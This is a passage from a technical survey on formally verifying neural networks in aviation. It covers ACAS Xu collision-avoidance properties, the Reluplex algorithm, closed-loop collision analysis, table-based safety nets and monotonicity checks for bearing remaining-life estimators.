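The increase in coverage is substantial, but it makes the specification less independent of the network. Conventional requirements exist before the code, and reviewers can judge them without it. An activation pattern comes from the trained network, changes whenever the developer retrains it, and has no meaning that a reviewer could compare with the system's intended function. If the network has learned to recognise 7s incorrectly, its pattern for 7 will include the error. The proof shows that the network gives a consistent answer for a large and varied set of inputs, but people still have to use labelled images to check whether those inputs are 7s.

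### Robustness as a necessary condition

Local robustness is usually defended as a necessary but not sufficient condition for safety. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* accordingly calls it an important low-level requirement for certification. The argument holds when the radius is small enough that all images within it show the same object. If the network gives two such images different labels, at least one label is wrong. A counterexample therefore proves that the network makes an error, without requiring a definition of the object.

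A correct network would fail a robustness requirement at an input close to a real boundary, such as a scan between two grades of a disease, because its answer has to change within a short distance. Developers therefore have to choose reference inputs that are clearly on one side of the boundary.

Robustness also treats all changes of label as equally bad. Qin and colleagues point out that a self-driving car's vision system may be allowed to mistake a dog for a cat, but not a tree for another car. They wrote a specification that assigns a distance *d*(*i*, *j*) to each confusion between a true label *i* and a predicted label *j*, and limits the expected distance over the ball:

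Σⱼ *d*(*i*, *j*) × *P*(*j* | *x*) ≤ a chosen limit

Someone who knows the application has to supply those distances. Where the subject provides a rule, the specification can do without labelled examples. Qin and colleagues considered a network that predicts the next state of a swinging pendulum with friction. Such a pendulum never gains energy, so the predicted state must have no more energy than the current one. This condition applies to every state the pendulum can be in, including those nobody has recorded.

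## Aircraft collision avoidance: a network checked against an existing table

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that the FAA has been developing for unmanned aircraft. Engineers had computed what it should advise in every situation before anyone trained a network to do it. It belongs to the ACAS X family, the intended successor to the collision-avoidance system now mandatory on large commercial aircraft. Once a second, ACAS Xu takes measurements of its own aircraft (the ownship) and a nearby one (the intruder) and issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means that no action is needed, or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

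### Compressing the table

The designers of ACAS X did not write rules for when to turn. They described an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model in which each advisory changes the probabilities of what happens next, and looked for the advisories that best reduce the risk of collision without too many unnecessary alerts. An optimisation method called dynamic programming gave every advisory a score in every situation, and the designers stored the scores in a lookup table. Seven quantities determine which entry applies:

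- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the ownship's heading, in radians, with positive angles to the left
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's
- *v*_own and *v*_int, the two speeds in feet per second
- τ, the time in seconds until the aircraft are no longer separated vertically
- the previous advisory

The table is too big for aircraft computers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the raw output of the optimisation at hundreds of gigabytes. Even after engineers thinned it by a factor of about 180, the table for horizontal turns exceeds 2 GB, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory.

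Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the scores. The version that Katz and colleagues analysed consists of 45 networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of τ. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and produces a score for each of the five advisories, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, in six hidden layers of 50, and about 13,300 weights and biases. Together, the 45 networks take up less than 3 MB.

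An engineer can inspect any of the finite number of entries in a table, but a network also gives an answer for every value between them. Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks, because no number of simulations can rule out a fault between the tested points.

### The ten properties

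Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the networks to satisfy. Two members of the group, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, had worked on ACAS X and on compressing its table, so the properties reflect expert knowledge of the system. The properties require that the system not order unnecessary turns, that it give consistent advisories throughout a region where one advisory is expected, and that it not order strong turns when the aircraft will stay vertically separated for a long time.

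Written as an input condition *P* and an output condition *Q*, three of them are:

| Property | In words | *P* | *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | If the intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching, do not report clear of conflict | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; *v*_own ≥ 980; *v*_int ≥ 960 | "Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, turn strongly right | 250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400; 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005; 100 ≤ *v*_own ≤ 400; 0 ≤ *v*_int ≤ 400 | "Strong right" has the lowest score |
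| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", keep it or report clear of conflict | 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π; −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1; 600 ≤ *v*_own ≤ 1,200; 600 ≤ *v*_int ≤ 1,200 | "Weak left" or "clear of conflict" has the lowest score |

These specifications are much stronger than local robustness. They state the right advisory, or at least rule out a wrong one, and they cover whole regions of the input space without needing a labelled example. However, nobody derived them from the official requirements for ACAS Xu. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) objects that the ten specifications have no explicit link to the standard and are not enough for certification.

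### How Reluplex works

A verifier searches for a counterexample to each property. Everything in this search except the ReLUs is linear, and the simplex method is a long-established, efficient procedure for linear problems. It gives every variable a provisional value, then corrects out-of-range variables one at a time while keeping all the equations true. If a variable is out of range and no other variable can be adjusted to correct it, the problem has no solution.

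Reluplex extends the simplex method to handle ReLUs. It represents each neuron by two variables, *b* for the sum going into the ReLU and *f* for the value coming out, and at first does not enforce the rule that *f* = max(0, *b*). It then repairs violations of that rule the way simplex repairs out-of-range variables.

Katz and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a network that has one input *x* and two hidden neurons:

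*b*₁ = *x*, *b*₂ = −*x*, *y* = *f*₁ + *f*₂

The question is whether an *x* between 0 and 1 can give an output *y* between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex proceeds as follows:

1. It sets every variable to 0. All the equations hold, but *y* is below its minimum of 0.5.
2. It raises *y* to 0.5. To keep *y* = *f*₁ + *f*₂ true, it also raises *f*₁ to 0.5.
3. All variables are now in range, but the first neuron breaks the ReLU rule, since *f*₁ is 0.5 and *b*₁ is 0. Reluplex raises *b*₁ to 0.5.
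4. The equation *b*₁ = *x* now requires *x* = 0.5, and *b*₂ = −*x* requires *b*₂ = −0.5. The second neuron obeys the rule because *f*₂ = max(0, −0.5) = 0.

Every condition holds, so *x* = 0.5 is a solution. Reluplex found it without splitting the problem into cases, whereas a verifier that split on every neuron would have had four cases to consider.

Repairs do not always succeed, because correcting one neuron can make another incorrect. When Reluplex has repaired the same neuron five times, it splits the problem on that neuron, as branch and bound does. It also tightens the range of each variable as it goes, which can show that other neurons need no split. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the neurons, they could settle the rest this way. When a case leads to a contradiction, Reluplex identifies the earlier split that caused it and can undo several splits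 at once.

This made a large difference in practice. Katz and colleagues gave eight simple queries about two of the networks to Reluplex and five general-purpose solvers, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds, while the best of the other solvers answered three.

Reluplex is sound and complete as a mathematical procedure, but the program uses rounded arithmetic for speed. It measures the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee soundness. An assessor would need to consider this before accepting a result as a proof.

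### What Katz and colleagues found

| Property | Requirement | Networks tested | Result | Hours for completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved on 41, out of time on 4 | 109.6 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved on 1, violated on 35 | 23.0 |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 7.8 |
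| 4 | Slower intruder ahead, moving away: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 3.5 |
| 5 | Near intruder from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50.1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11.1 |
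| 9 | Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 27.7 |
| 10 | Distant intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

Six of the ten properties held on every network tested. The completed runs took about ten days of computing in total. The networks are still a benchmark in the 2026 contest between verifiers. The time limits for a whole benchmark in that contest can total at most six hours, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

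Katz and colleagues treated the two violated properties differently. They accepted the violations of property 2 and gave up the requirement, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. For property 8, they compared the counterexample with the lookup table and found that the network's output differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The researchers could therefore use the table to determine whether the network or the property was wrong, which is impossible for most neural networks.

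In addition to the ten properties, Katz and colleagues tested local robustness. They chose five arbitrary inputs to one network and checked whether the advisory stayed the same when each input quantity changed by up to 0.1, 0.075, 0.05, 0.025 or 0.01. Three of the inputs were robust to all of these changes. The other two were robust to changes of up to 0.025 but not 0.05. The hardest single proof took about four hours.

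Their follow-up paper, *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), recommended a version of robustness that limits the change in each score, so that it also makes sense near a boundary between two advisories. With the radius fixed at 0.018, four of five points passed when every score had to change by less than 0.02. The fifth passed only when the limit was 0.03, after more than ten hours on one machine or two and a half hours on five machines. Reluplex could prove global robustness only for networks with a few dozen neurons. The robustness tests therefore covered tiny neighbourhoods of five inputs, whereas property 6 alone covers intruders at distances from 12,000 to 62,000 feet.

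### Why the proved properties do not make the system safe

Property 3 applies when the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they will meet in less than a second. In that time, even a strong turn moves the ownship sideways by less than 25 feet. A near mid-air collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation, so if the aircraft are at the same altitude, a network can satisfy property 3 without preventing any near collisions.

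All ten properties concern a single run of a network, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a long series of advisories, each of which moves the ownship and so changes the next input. To check whether they collide, a verifier has to analyse the closed loop, meaning the networks together with the aircraft they steer. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analyses this loop for the full range of speeds and directions.

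The assumptions favoured the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows each advisory immediately and exactly. Each encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the range at which the system becomes active. The encounter is unsafe if the aircraft later come within 500 feet without vertical separation.

Bak and Tran first simplified the networks' inputs by rounding positions, speeds and headings to a grid before each run. This reduces the infinite number of possible inputs to a finite number, so the analysis only has to run the networks and never has to reason about individual neurons. They then worked backwards from the collisions:

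1. Divide all the unsafe states into small sets. With steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, there are 1,267,200 sets.
2. For each set, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier for a given advisory to bring them there.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states, and keep only the states in which the networks really issue that advisory.
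4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, no encounter leads to that collision. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, the analysis has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.

A collision path for the rounded system might not exist in the original one, so Bak and Tran replayed each path on the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft did not collide in the replay, they made the grid finer and tried again. They proved that this process eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a real collision in the original system.

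It usually found real collisions in less than a minute. In one encounter, the ownship flies at 114 feet per second and the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second. The ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path. When the aircraft are about 54,500 feet apart, the system orders a weak right turn and keeps ordering right turns for almost a minute. These turns bring the ownship back into the intruder's path, and the aircraft pass within 254 feet of each other. Judging by their starting positions and speeds, they would have passed about 4,250 feet apart if neither had turned.

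In another encounter, the intruder is slow and the collision comes after more than two and a half minutes. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right. At that moment the intruder crosses the line directly behind the ownship, and θ jumps from −π to π. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause. A local robustness test would not detect it, because two almost identical positions on either side of the line have θ values at opposite ends of the range, so no small ball of inputs contains both.

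Random simulation rarely finds such cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters and found an average of 17 collisions per batch when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, and 0.07 when their vertical separation was changing. In the same-altitude simulations, no collision involved an ownship flying faster than about 452 feet per second, but the backward analysis found one at about 882.

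Bak and Tran also proved safety under narrower conditions. They restricted the ownship to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, used a finer grid, and checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes, finding no possible collision. The proof applies to the networks with rounded inputs. A manufacturer could make it apply to the product by building the rounding into the system, though this would slightly worsen performance. The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second.

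More limited closed-loop studies have had reassuring results. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023) examined five of the 45 networks, those for aircraft at the same altitude, and proved that the ownship was safe in every scenario it considered. This is compatible with the result above, which covers the whole operating range rather than selected scenarios. A certifier would need evidence for the whole range, or a justified reason for excluding the conditions outside those scenarios.

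Bak and Tran's results concern an early prototype and do not establish whether the original table would have produced the same turn commands. Developers had judged the system by how much it reduced near collisions across many simulated encounters. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on that measure and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened. The fault in the first encounter may therefore lie in the compression, in the table or in both.

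### A network with no table

Some collision-avoidance networks are trained without an existing table. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace described an analysis he carried out with Cong Liu and Denis Osipychev of one such network from Boeing. Boeing's developers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions in a simulator and receives rewards and penalties. The network received penalties for coming within 2,000 metres of the intruder and rewards for returning to its original route. It has eight inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and its output is a turn rate of up to 3 degrees per second in either direction. It had already flown in a test with two real aircraft.

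The three researchers used Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Marabou accepts only linear conditions, but the distance between two moving aircraft involves sines and cosines. They avoided a full closed-loop analysis by examining only the moment when the aircraft are exactly 2,000 metres apart. If both fly at speed *v*, the distance changes at the rate

*v*(cos α − cos φ)

where α is the angle to the intruder minus the difference between the two headings, and φ is the angle to the intruder after the ownship has turned for one second. For angles between 0 and 180 degrees, a larger angle has a smaller cosine, so the distance shrinks whenever α is greater than φ. This happens when the ownship turns by more than the difference in headings. The condition is linear, and Marabou can check it.

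The researchers considered only heading differences of less than 3 degrees, because at larger differences no turn the network could order would change whether the aircraft were getting closer. They found violations at every intruder angle they sampled. In each case, the network ordered a turn that brought the aircraft closer when it could have kept them at the minimum distance.

They also wrote down what they expected in six typical encounters, such as a head-on approach or an intruder overtaking from behind. The network met the expectation in only one. When the aircraft fly in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the ownship always turns away from the intruder, as it should. But it does not always turn away from an incoming intruder at the minimum distance. In a separate robustness test, changing the inputs by 0.02 at one point switched the network's output from a strong left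 turn to a right turn.

The researchers attribute these failures to the training simulator, which rarely produced such critical situations, so the network had little opportunity to learn what to do in them. Their method checks one second at a time and does not show whether the aircraft would ever reach the states in which the network fails. Even so, it found faults that the flight test had not revealed. Correcting them is harder than for ACAS Xu because the engineers can judge the network's answers only against their own expectations.

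### Falling back on the table

Where a table exists, engineers can check a network against all of it instead of against a few selected properties. Some disagreement is unavoidable because compression by neural networks alone loses information (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025, *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*). Damour and colleagues proposed keeping the parts of the table where the network is wrong, which they called a safety net. During flight, a small conventional program checks whether the current situation falls in one of the stored regions. If it does, the system uses the table's advisory. Otherwise, it uses the network's.

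To find the regions to store, Damour and colleagues divided the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring points of the table. The network passes a box if every advisory it can give anywhere inside is one that the table allows there:

advisories of the network in the box ⊆ advisories of the table in the box

To make verification feasible, they assumed that the aircraft were at the same altitude and flew at fixed speeds, which reduced the number of boxes from about 37 billion to 304,000. They first ran a fast, incomplete verifier on all 304,000, which took about 15 minutes. Reluplex and another complete verifier then needed two to three days for the boxes that remained undecided.

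Christensen and colleagues report that the two best designs in that study agreed with the table 95.4% and 95.8% of the time, and that their safety nets needed only 162 and 39 kB. They give the sizes of the networks themselves as 122 and 218 MB. These sizes are hard to reconcile with the less than 3 MB that Katz and colleagues reported for 45 networks, since the smaller design has layers of the same width as those networks.

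*Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) develops an unusually direct certification argument for this design. The table is the specification, so showing that the combined system always agrees with it amounts to testing the system exhaustively against its requirements. Nobody has to trace individual weights to requirements or estimate how well the network generalises.

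Christensen and colleagues extended the idea and published the first open-source version. They used HCAS and VCAS, simplified public systems for horizontal and vertical avoidance based on early ACAS X prototypes. They ran the networks on every point of the tables and stored the points where the answer was wrong, instead of proving anything about boxes. They also trained the networks to output only the best advisory instead of a score for each one, which typically reduced the number of errors at least tenfold in smaller networks.

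| | HCAS (horizontal) | VCAS (vertical) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Share of points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both systems would fit in the memory of current avionics, and both run in well under a millisecond on a workstation. Christensen and colleagues compare the totals with the 4 GiB that a table-only system would need, but this is misleading because that figure is for the real ACAS Xu, which is much larger than HCAS and VCAS. HCAS, for example, fixes both aircraft at a single speed. Its 40 networks cover about 2.15 million table points, so a plain list of the best advisory at each point, at one byte per entry, would take about 2 MiB. That is less than half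 the size of the safety-net version, and it would give the same answers. For VCAS, the plain list would take about 35 MiB instead of 223 MiB. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage could reduce the VCAS total to about 20 MiB, but it would shrink the plain list too.

Networks may still save memory at full scale, where Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of the ACAS Xu table has about 1.2 billion points. They present their own figures as a demonstration of the method and expect a production version to be considerably larger, so it is not yet known whether that version would fit in an aircraft's computer.

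Their guarantee is also narrower than the one Damour and colleagues offered, because it applies only at the points of the table. The system rounds every real situation to the nearest point before choosing an advisory, whereas the original ACAS X interpolates between neighbouring points. The box method proves agreement throughout the space between points, but it took days of computing for a small part of the problem.

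A safety net also reproduces any mistakes in the table. If following the table would turn a slow aircraft into the path of a faster one, a system that always agrees with the table will do the same. Closed-loop analysis is still necessary, although it then tests the table's design more than the network.

The method's most serious limitation is that it works only where a table exists. Cofer observes that machine learning is not necessary for ACAS Xu, because an alternative is available and the networks only save memory or computing time. He thinks engineers may therefore be able to show that such a network has no unintended functions. The Boeing network had no such table, so the test aircraft carried a conventional backup planner. A monitoring program predicted where each planner's route would take the aircraft relative to the intruder, and selected one of the two. This arrangement needs no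 specification of the network, but it does need a way to recognise a dangerous route, which here means measuring the distance between the two aircraft.

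## Estimating the remaining life of aircraft parts: robustness and monotonicity

Airlines traditionally inspect or replace parts such as bearings and pumps at fixed intervals. Predictive maintenance relies instead on an estimate of each part's remaining useful life, the time it can keep working before it fails. Nobody can calculate this exactly for a particular bearing, so unlike with ACAS Xu, engineers have no table of correct answers to check a network against. But they do know that worn metal does not repair itself, so stronger signs of wear should never lengthen the estimate.

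Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, trained three networks for this task on records of mechanical parts deteriorating in flight. Each network takes a series of recent sensor readings and outputs the remaining life as a single number. The networks are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small group of weights at each position along the input. They have between 5,500 and 28,000 neurons (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022, *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*), while each ACAS Xu network has 300.

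Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) tested whether formal proofs could support certification, using an estimator of this kind for bearings. They called the project ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance) and published their report in April 2023. Learning assurance is EASA's term for planned evidence that a trained model meets its requirements, generalises and is robust. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes the estimator's output as an aid to maintenance on the ground. The output isn't used to steer the aircraft, but an overestimate could leave a worn bearing in service.

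### Three types of property

Collins wrote three types of property for its networks and submitted them to the annual competition for verifiers. In the formulas below, *f* is the network and *x*₀ is a window of sensor readings from the test data. The formulas treat each percentage as relative to the recorded value.

The first type is local robustness:

for every *x*: if |*x*ⱼ − *x*₀ⱼ| ≤ ε|*x*₀ⱼ| for each *j* in *S*, and *x*ⱼ = *x*₀ⱼ for every other *j*, then |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₀)| ≤ δ

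Here *S* is a set of 2 to 16 inputs, ε lies between 0.05 and 0.40, and δ is the largest acceptable change in the estimate. Aviation documents often call this property stability. In Cofer's terms, "robustness" concerns inputs near the edge of the operational design domain.

Monotonicity applies to inputs that rise as the part wears. If *W* is a set of such inputs, the property is:

for every *x*: if *x*₀ⱼ ≤ *x*ⱼ ≤ (1 + *s*)*x*₀ⱼ for each *j* in *W*, and *x*ⱼ = *x*₀ⱼ for every other *j*, then *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x*₀)

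The maximum shift *s* lies between 0.05 and 0.20.

An if-then property gives a range for each input and a range for the answer:

for every *x*: if *a*ⱼ ≤ *x*ⱼ ≤ *b*ⱼ for every *j*, then *L* ≤ *f*(*x*) ≤ *U*

For example, an engineer might require an estimate of at least 500 hours when all vibration readings are typical of a new bearing. Collins supplied several properties of this type, with input ranges of different widths.

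Checking monotonicity can reveal errors that a local robustness test misses. Suppose a network estimates 200 hours of remaining life for one window and 205 hours after the vibration readings rise by 10%. With δ set to 10 hours, this change passes the robustness test but violates monotonicity, because the estimate should not rise when vibration increases. A fall from 200 hours to 120 would satisfy monotonicity but fail the robustness test.

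A proof of monotonicity over the whole input space would also let one known output limit the outputs for inputs far from it. If the network estimated that a bearing had 50 hours left, it could not estimate more than 50 for any bearing with the same or higher wear readings and everything else equal. A local proof guarantees this only within the range set by *s*.

### Justifying the ranges

The physics of wear justifies the direction of the monotonicity property but does not limit the size of the shift. If more wear never lengthens a part's life, the requirement is as reasonable for a 50% shift as for a 5% shift, provided a real part could produce the shifted readings.

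As with images, a robustness requirement can be wrong if the radius is too large. Suppose a vibration sensor is accurate to within 5%. Readings of 1.00 and 1.04 could then come from the same bearing in the same condition, so a network should not give very different estimates for them. Readings of 1.00 and 1.40 differ by too much to be explained by sensor error, and a good estimator should respond to the difference. Collins's benchmark description gives the range of 5% to 40% without deriving it from any sensor's accuracy. A certification argument would need the measured error of the sensors on the aircraft.

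An assessor can check such a figure by comparing the sensor with a calibrated instrument, so it is easier to defend than the usual radius for images. Engineers can measure a camera's noise too, but no data sheet states a limit for the effect of fog, glare or a different viewing angle.

Engineers still have to choose the radius ε after measuring sensor error, because random errors often have no firm upper limit. If the errors are normally distributed and ε is three standard deviations, about 0.27% of readings will fall outside the radius. With 16 independent readings per window, about 4% of windows will contain at least one such reading, and the proof will not cover those windows. A larger radius would cover more windows, but the network would be less likely to satisfy the property. A broken sensor can be wrong by any amount and needs a separate check.

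The tolerance δ also needs justification. An error of 50 hours is minor when a bearing has 2,000 hours left but dangerous when it has 40. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024), a presentation on networks that replace engineering calculations, allows for this by using limits that can vary with the input. Every input *z* within 5% of *x* must give an answer between a lower limit *l*(*x*) and an upper limit *u*(*x*).

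Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026), in *veriFIRE*, took their ranges from a sensor manufacturer's data. They studied an airborne wildfire detector from the defence company Elbit Systems that works with infrared images. A distant fire is smaller than one pixel, so its appearance depends mainly on how the sensor's optics blur it, and the blur differs slightly between sensors of the same model. The manufacturer supplied a function ψ, checked against laboratory measurements, that gives the spread of the fire's energy over a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. The requirement is:

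for every position (*x*, *y*), blur σ and intensity *I* in their ranges: *f*(background with *I* × ψ(*x*, *y*, σ) added) ≥ τ

The position is the fire's location within the central pixel, and τ is the score at which the system raises an alarm. Each of the four varying quantities has a physical meaning, so this specification avoids the usual arbitrary limit on pixel changes even though the input is an image.

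Refaeli and colleagues set the lower limit on fire intensity by running simulations to find a faint fire that the detector classified correctly. Fires too faint for the detector fall outside the specification, so the property can't show whether the detector is sensitive enough. They also had to train a second network to imitate ψ, because current verifiers cannot readily process ψ itself. A proof applies to the real sensor only as far as this imitation is accurate.

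### What the verifiers proved and refuted

The 2026 contest included 62 queries about the Collins networks. The verifiers proved 45 and found counterexamples to the other 17, as Ladner and colleagues report. Seven of the ten tools that attempted the benchmark answered every query within the time limit.

These networks are far larger than those for ACAS Xu, but the queries are probably easier. Most robustness queries fix nearly all the inputs, so the verifier has to split fewer neurons.

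A script generated the robustness and monotonicity properties around randomly chosen test points, and the published totals combine all three types of property, so they do not show that the networks are faulty 27% of the time. A network that violates robustness at a radius of 40% may be responding correctly to a real difference in wear. Even a violation of monotonicity needs checking, because raising one vibration reading by 20% while leaving related readings unchanged may describe a bearing that could not exist.

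The wildfire study shows how much the number of varying quantities matters. Its monotonicity property requires that a brighter fire never lower the detector's score. Refaeli and colleagues placed an extra layer in front of the detector that takes one number, the intensity *s*, and produces the image:

image = background + *s* × fire pattern

The verifier then searched a single dimension instead of an entire image, and it answered every query in under five minutes. The blur queries, which involved four varying quantities and a second network, were much harder.

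Their monotonicity test does not fully check monotonicity, because it compares the score at each intensity only with the score at the starting intensity, *s* = 1. A score that rose from 0.6 to 0.9 and then fell to 0.7 would pass, although it is not monotonic. The Collins property has the same weakness, because it compares each shifted window only with the recorded one.

### Which certification objectives the proofs could support

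EASA and Collins concluded that formal methods could help assess a model's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour, all of which are among the objectives in EASA's guidance on machine learning. Proofs of local robustness are relevant to stability. Monotonicity and if-then properties are relevant to intended behaviour because they describe how the estimate should depend on wear. The project also used formal and statistical methods to assess data quality.

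EASA presented some of these methods as an efficient means of compliance (a way to show that a rule is met). A month after the report, Cofer was more cautious, saying that Collins had proposed formal methods as an "anticipated" means of compliance. The project did not certify the estimator, and its report did not recommend a particular tool.

EASA said the main obstacle was the limited size of the networks that tools can handle. Cofer thought that networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs, each with a known range, could eventually qualify even at assurance level A, but that complex networks could not yet meet the objectives. The bearing estimator falls between the two because its inputs are physical measurements, but a window can contain hundreds of them.

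### Measuring how often monotonicity fails

A verifier normally returns one counterexample when a property fails. An engineer cannot tell from this alone whether the network fails at a few unusual inputs or across much of its operating range. Vidot's doctoral thesis, *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique* (Toulouse, 2022), written in collaboration with Airbus, proposed measuring the extent of the failure by non-monotonic space coverage, the share of the input space where monotonicity does not hold.

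Vidot applied it to a network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance in place of a conventional calculation. A natural requirement is that putting a brake into a worse condition, with everything else unchanged, must never shorten the estimate. The method divides the input space into boxes and gives a solver two queries about each one: whether the box contains an input where the property fails, and whether it contains one where the property holds. If only the first answer is yes, the property fails throughout the box. If both are yes, the box is mixed, and the method can divide it further. The true share lies between two bounds:

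lower bound = volume of boxes where the property always fails ÷ total volume

upper bound = lower bound + (volume of mixed boxes ÷ total volume)

Suppose that landing speed, scaled to run from 0 to 1, is the only other input, and that the property fails at speeds between 0.42 and 0.50. The true share is 8%. Starting with ten equal boxes and halving any mixed box, the bounds close in on it as follows:

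| Width of smallest box | Property always fails | Mixed box | Bounds on the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Nowhere established | 0.40–0.50 | 0% to 10% |
| 0.05 | 0.45–0.50 | 0.40–0.45 | 5% to 10% |
| 0.025 | 0.425–0.50 | 0.40–0.425 | 7.5% to 10% |
| 0.0125 | 0.425–0.50 | 0.4125–0.425 | 7.5% to 8.75% |

The measure gives a certifier more than a pass or fail result, and it covers inputs between the test points. The boxes also show where the failures are, so a designer could switch to a conventional calculation in those regions, much as the safety net for ACAS Xu switches to the lookup table.

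The share is a volume, however, and does not measure how often an aircraft will meet the failing inputs. If the property failed at speeds between 0.42 and 0.50, the coverage would be 8%, even if half of all landings took place at those speeds. Engineers would have to weight each box by how often its inputs occur, which again depends on representative data. The measure also counts a violation of one centimetre the same as one of 300 metres.

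### Inputs between the test points

Vidot's method divides the whole input space, which is impractical when there are many inputs. Halving the range of each of 200 inputs once produces 2²⁰⁰ boxes, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. Collins therefore checked its robustness and monotonicity properties only around sampled points. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, object that such checks provide no guarantee for inputs far from the known ones, which a network is very likely to encounter in use.

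The 5% to 40% ranges understate the gap for the bearing estimator. A robustness query changes at most 16 inputs and holds the others at their recorded values. If the window contains 200 readings, the set of inputs the query covers has zero volume in the full input space. No such proof covers a new bearing whose other readings differ even slightly from the recorded ones.

Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), who carried out the Collins verification work, defend local checks as a practical approximation in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*. They replace properties meant to hold everywhere with a representative set of local properties at the points of the test dataset, which existing tools can handle. This is reasonable to the extent that real sensor histories occupy only a small part of the input space and the test data come from that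 part. But Kirov and colleagues left the supporting experiments and a mathematical bound on the approximation to future work. Without them, an assessor cannot tell how much assurance a given number of local proofs provides for a bearing outside the test dataset.

Collins has since developed a method for simpler networks that covers the whole input space. Engineers divide the space into regions and prove that the network's error stays below a threshold throughout each one (Clavière 2025, *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*). Where a proof fails, they obtain more data and divide the region further. The method works for inputs with few dimensions and known limits, and Clavière reports verifying an avionics function with it. It also requires the right answer at new points, which engineers can obtain when the network approximates a known function. But to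 learn the true remaining life of a bearing, they have to run it until it fails.

Even if the robustness and monotonicity properties held for every input, they would not fully specify the network. A network that outputs "1,000 hours" for every input satisfies all of them, and only an if-then property could rule it out. *Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) classes stability and monotonicity as non-functional requirements, which constrain how the estimate behaves without defining the correct estimate. A full specification would require |*f*(*x*) − true remaining life| ≤ δ for every window, but engineers know the true value only for parts that have already failed. The Collins approach therefore still needs accuracy tests on such parts. Cofer's list of evidence for simple networks also includes rigorous data management and a demonstration of generalisation.

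Proofs about a network also do not cover the software around it. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet and Elouazzani (2025) studied an algorithm that monitors reaction wheels, the spinning devices that turn a spacecraft. They used Marabou to check the small networks inside it, but could not verify the complete algorithm because its designers had not built it for formal verification.

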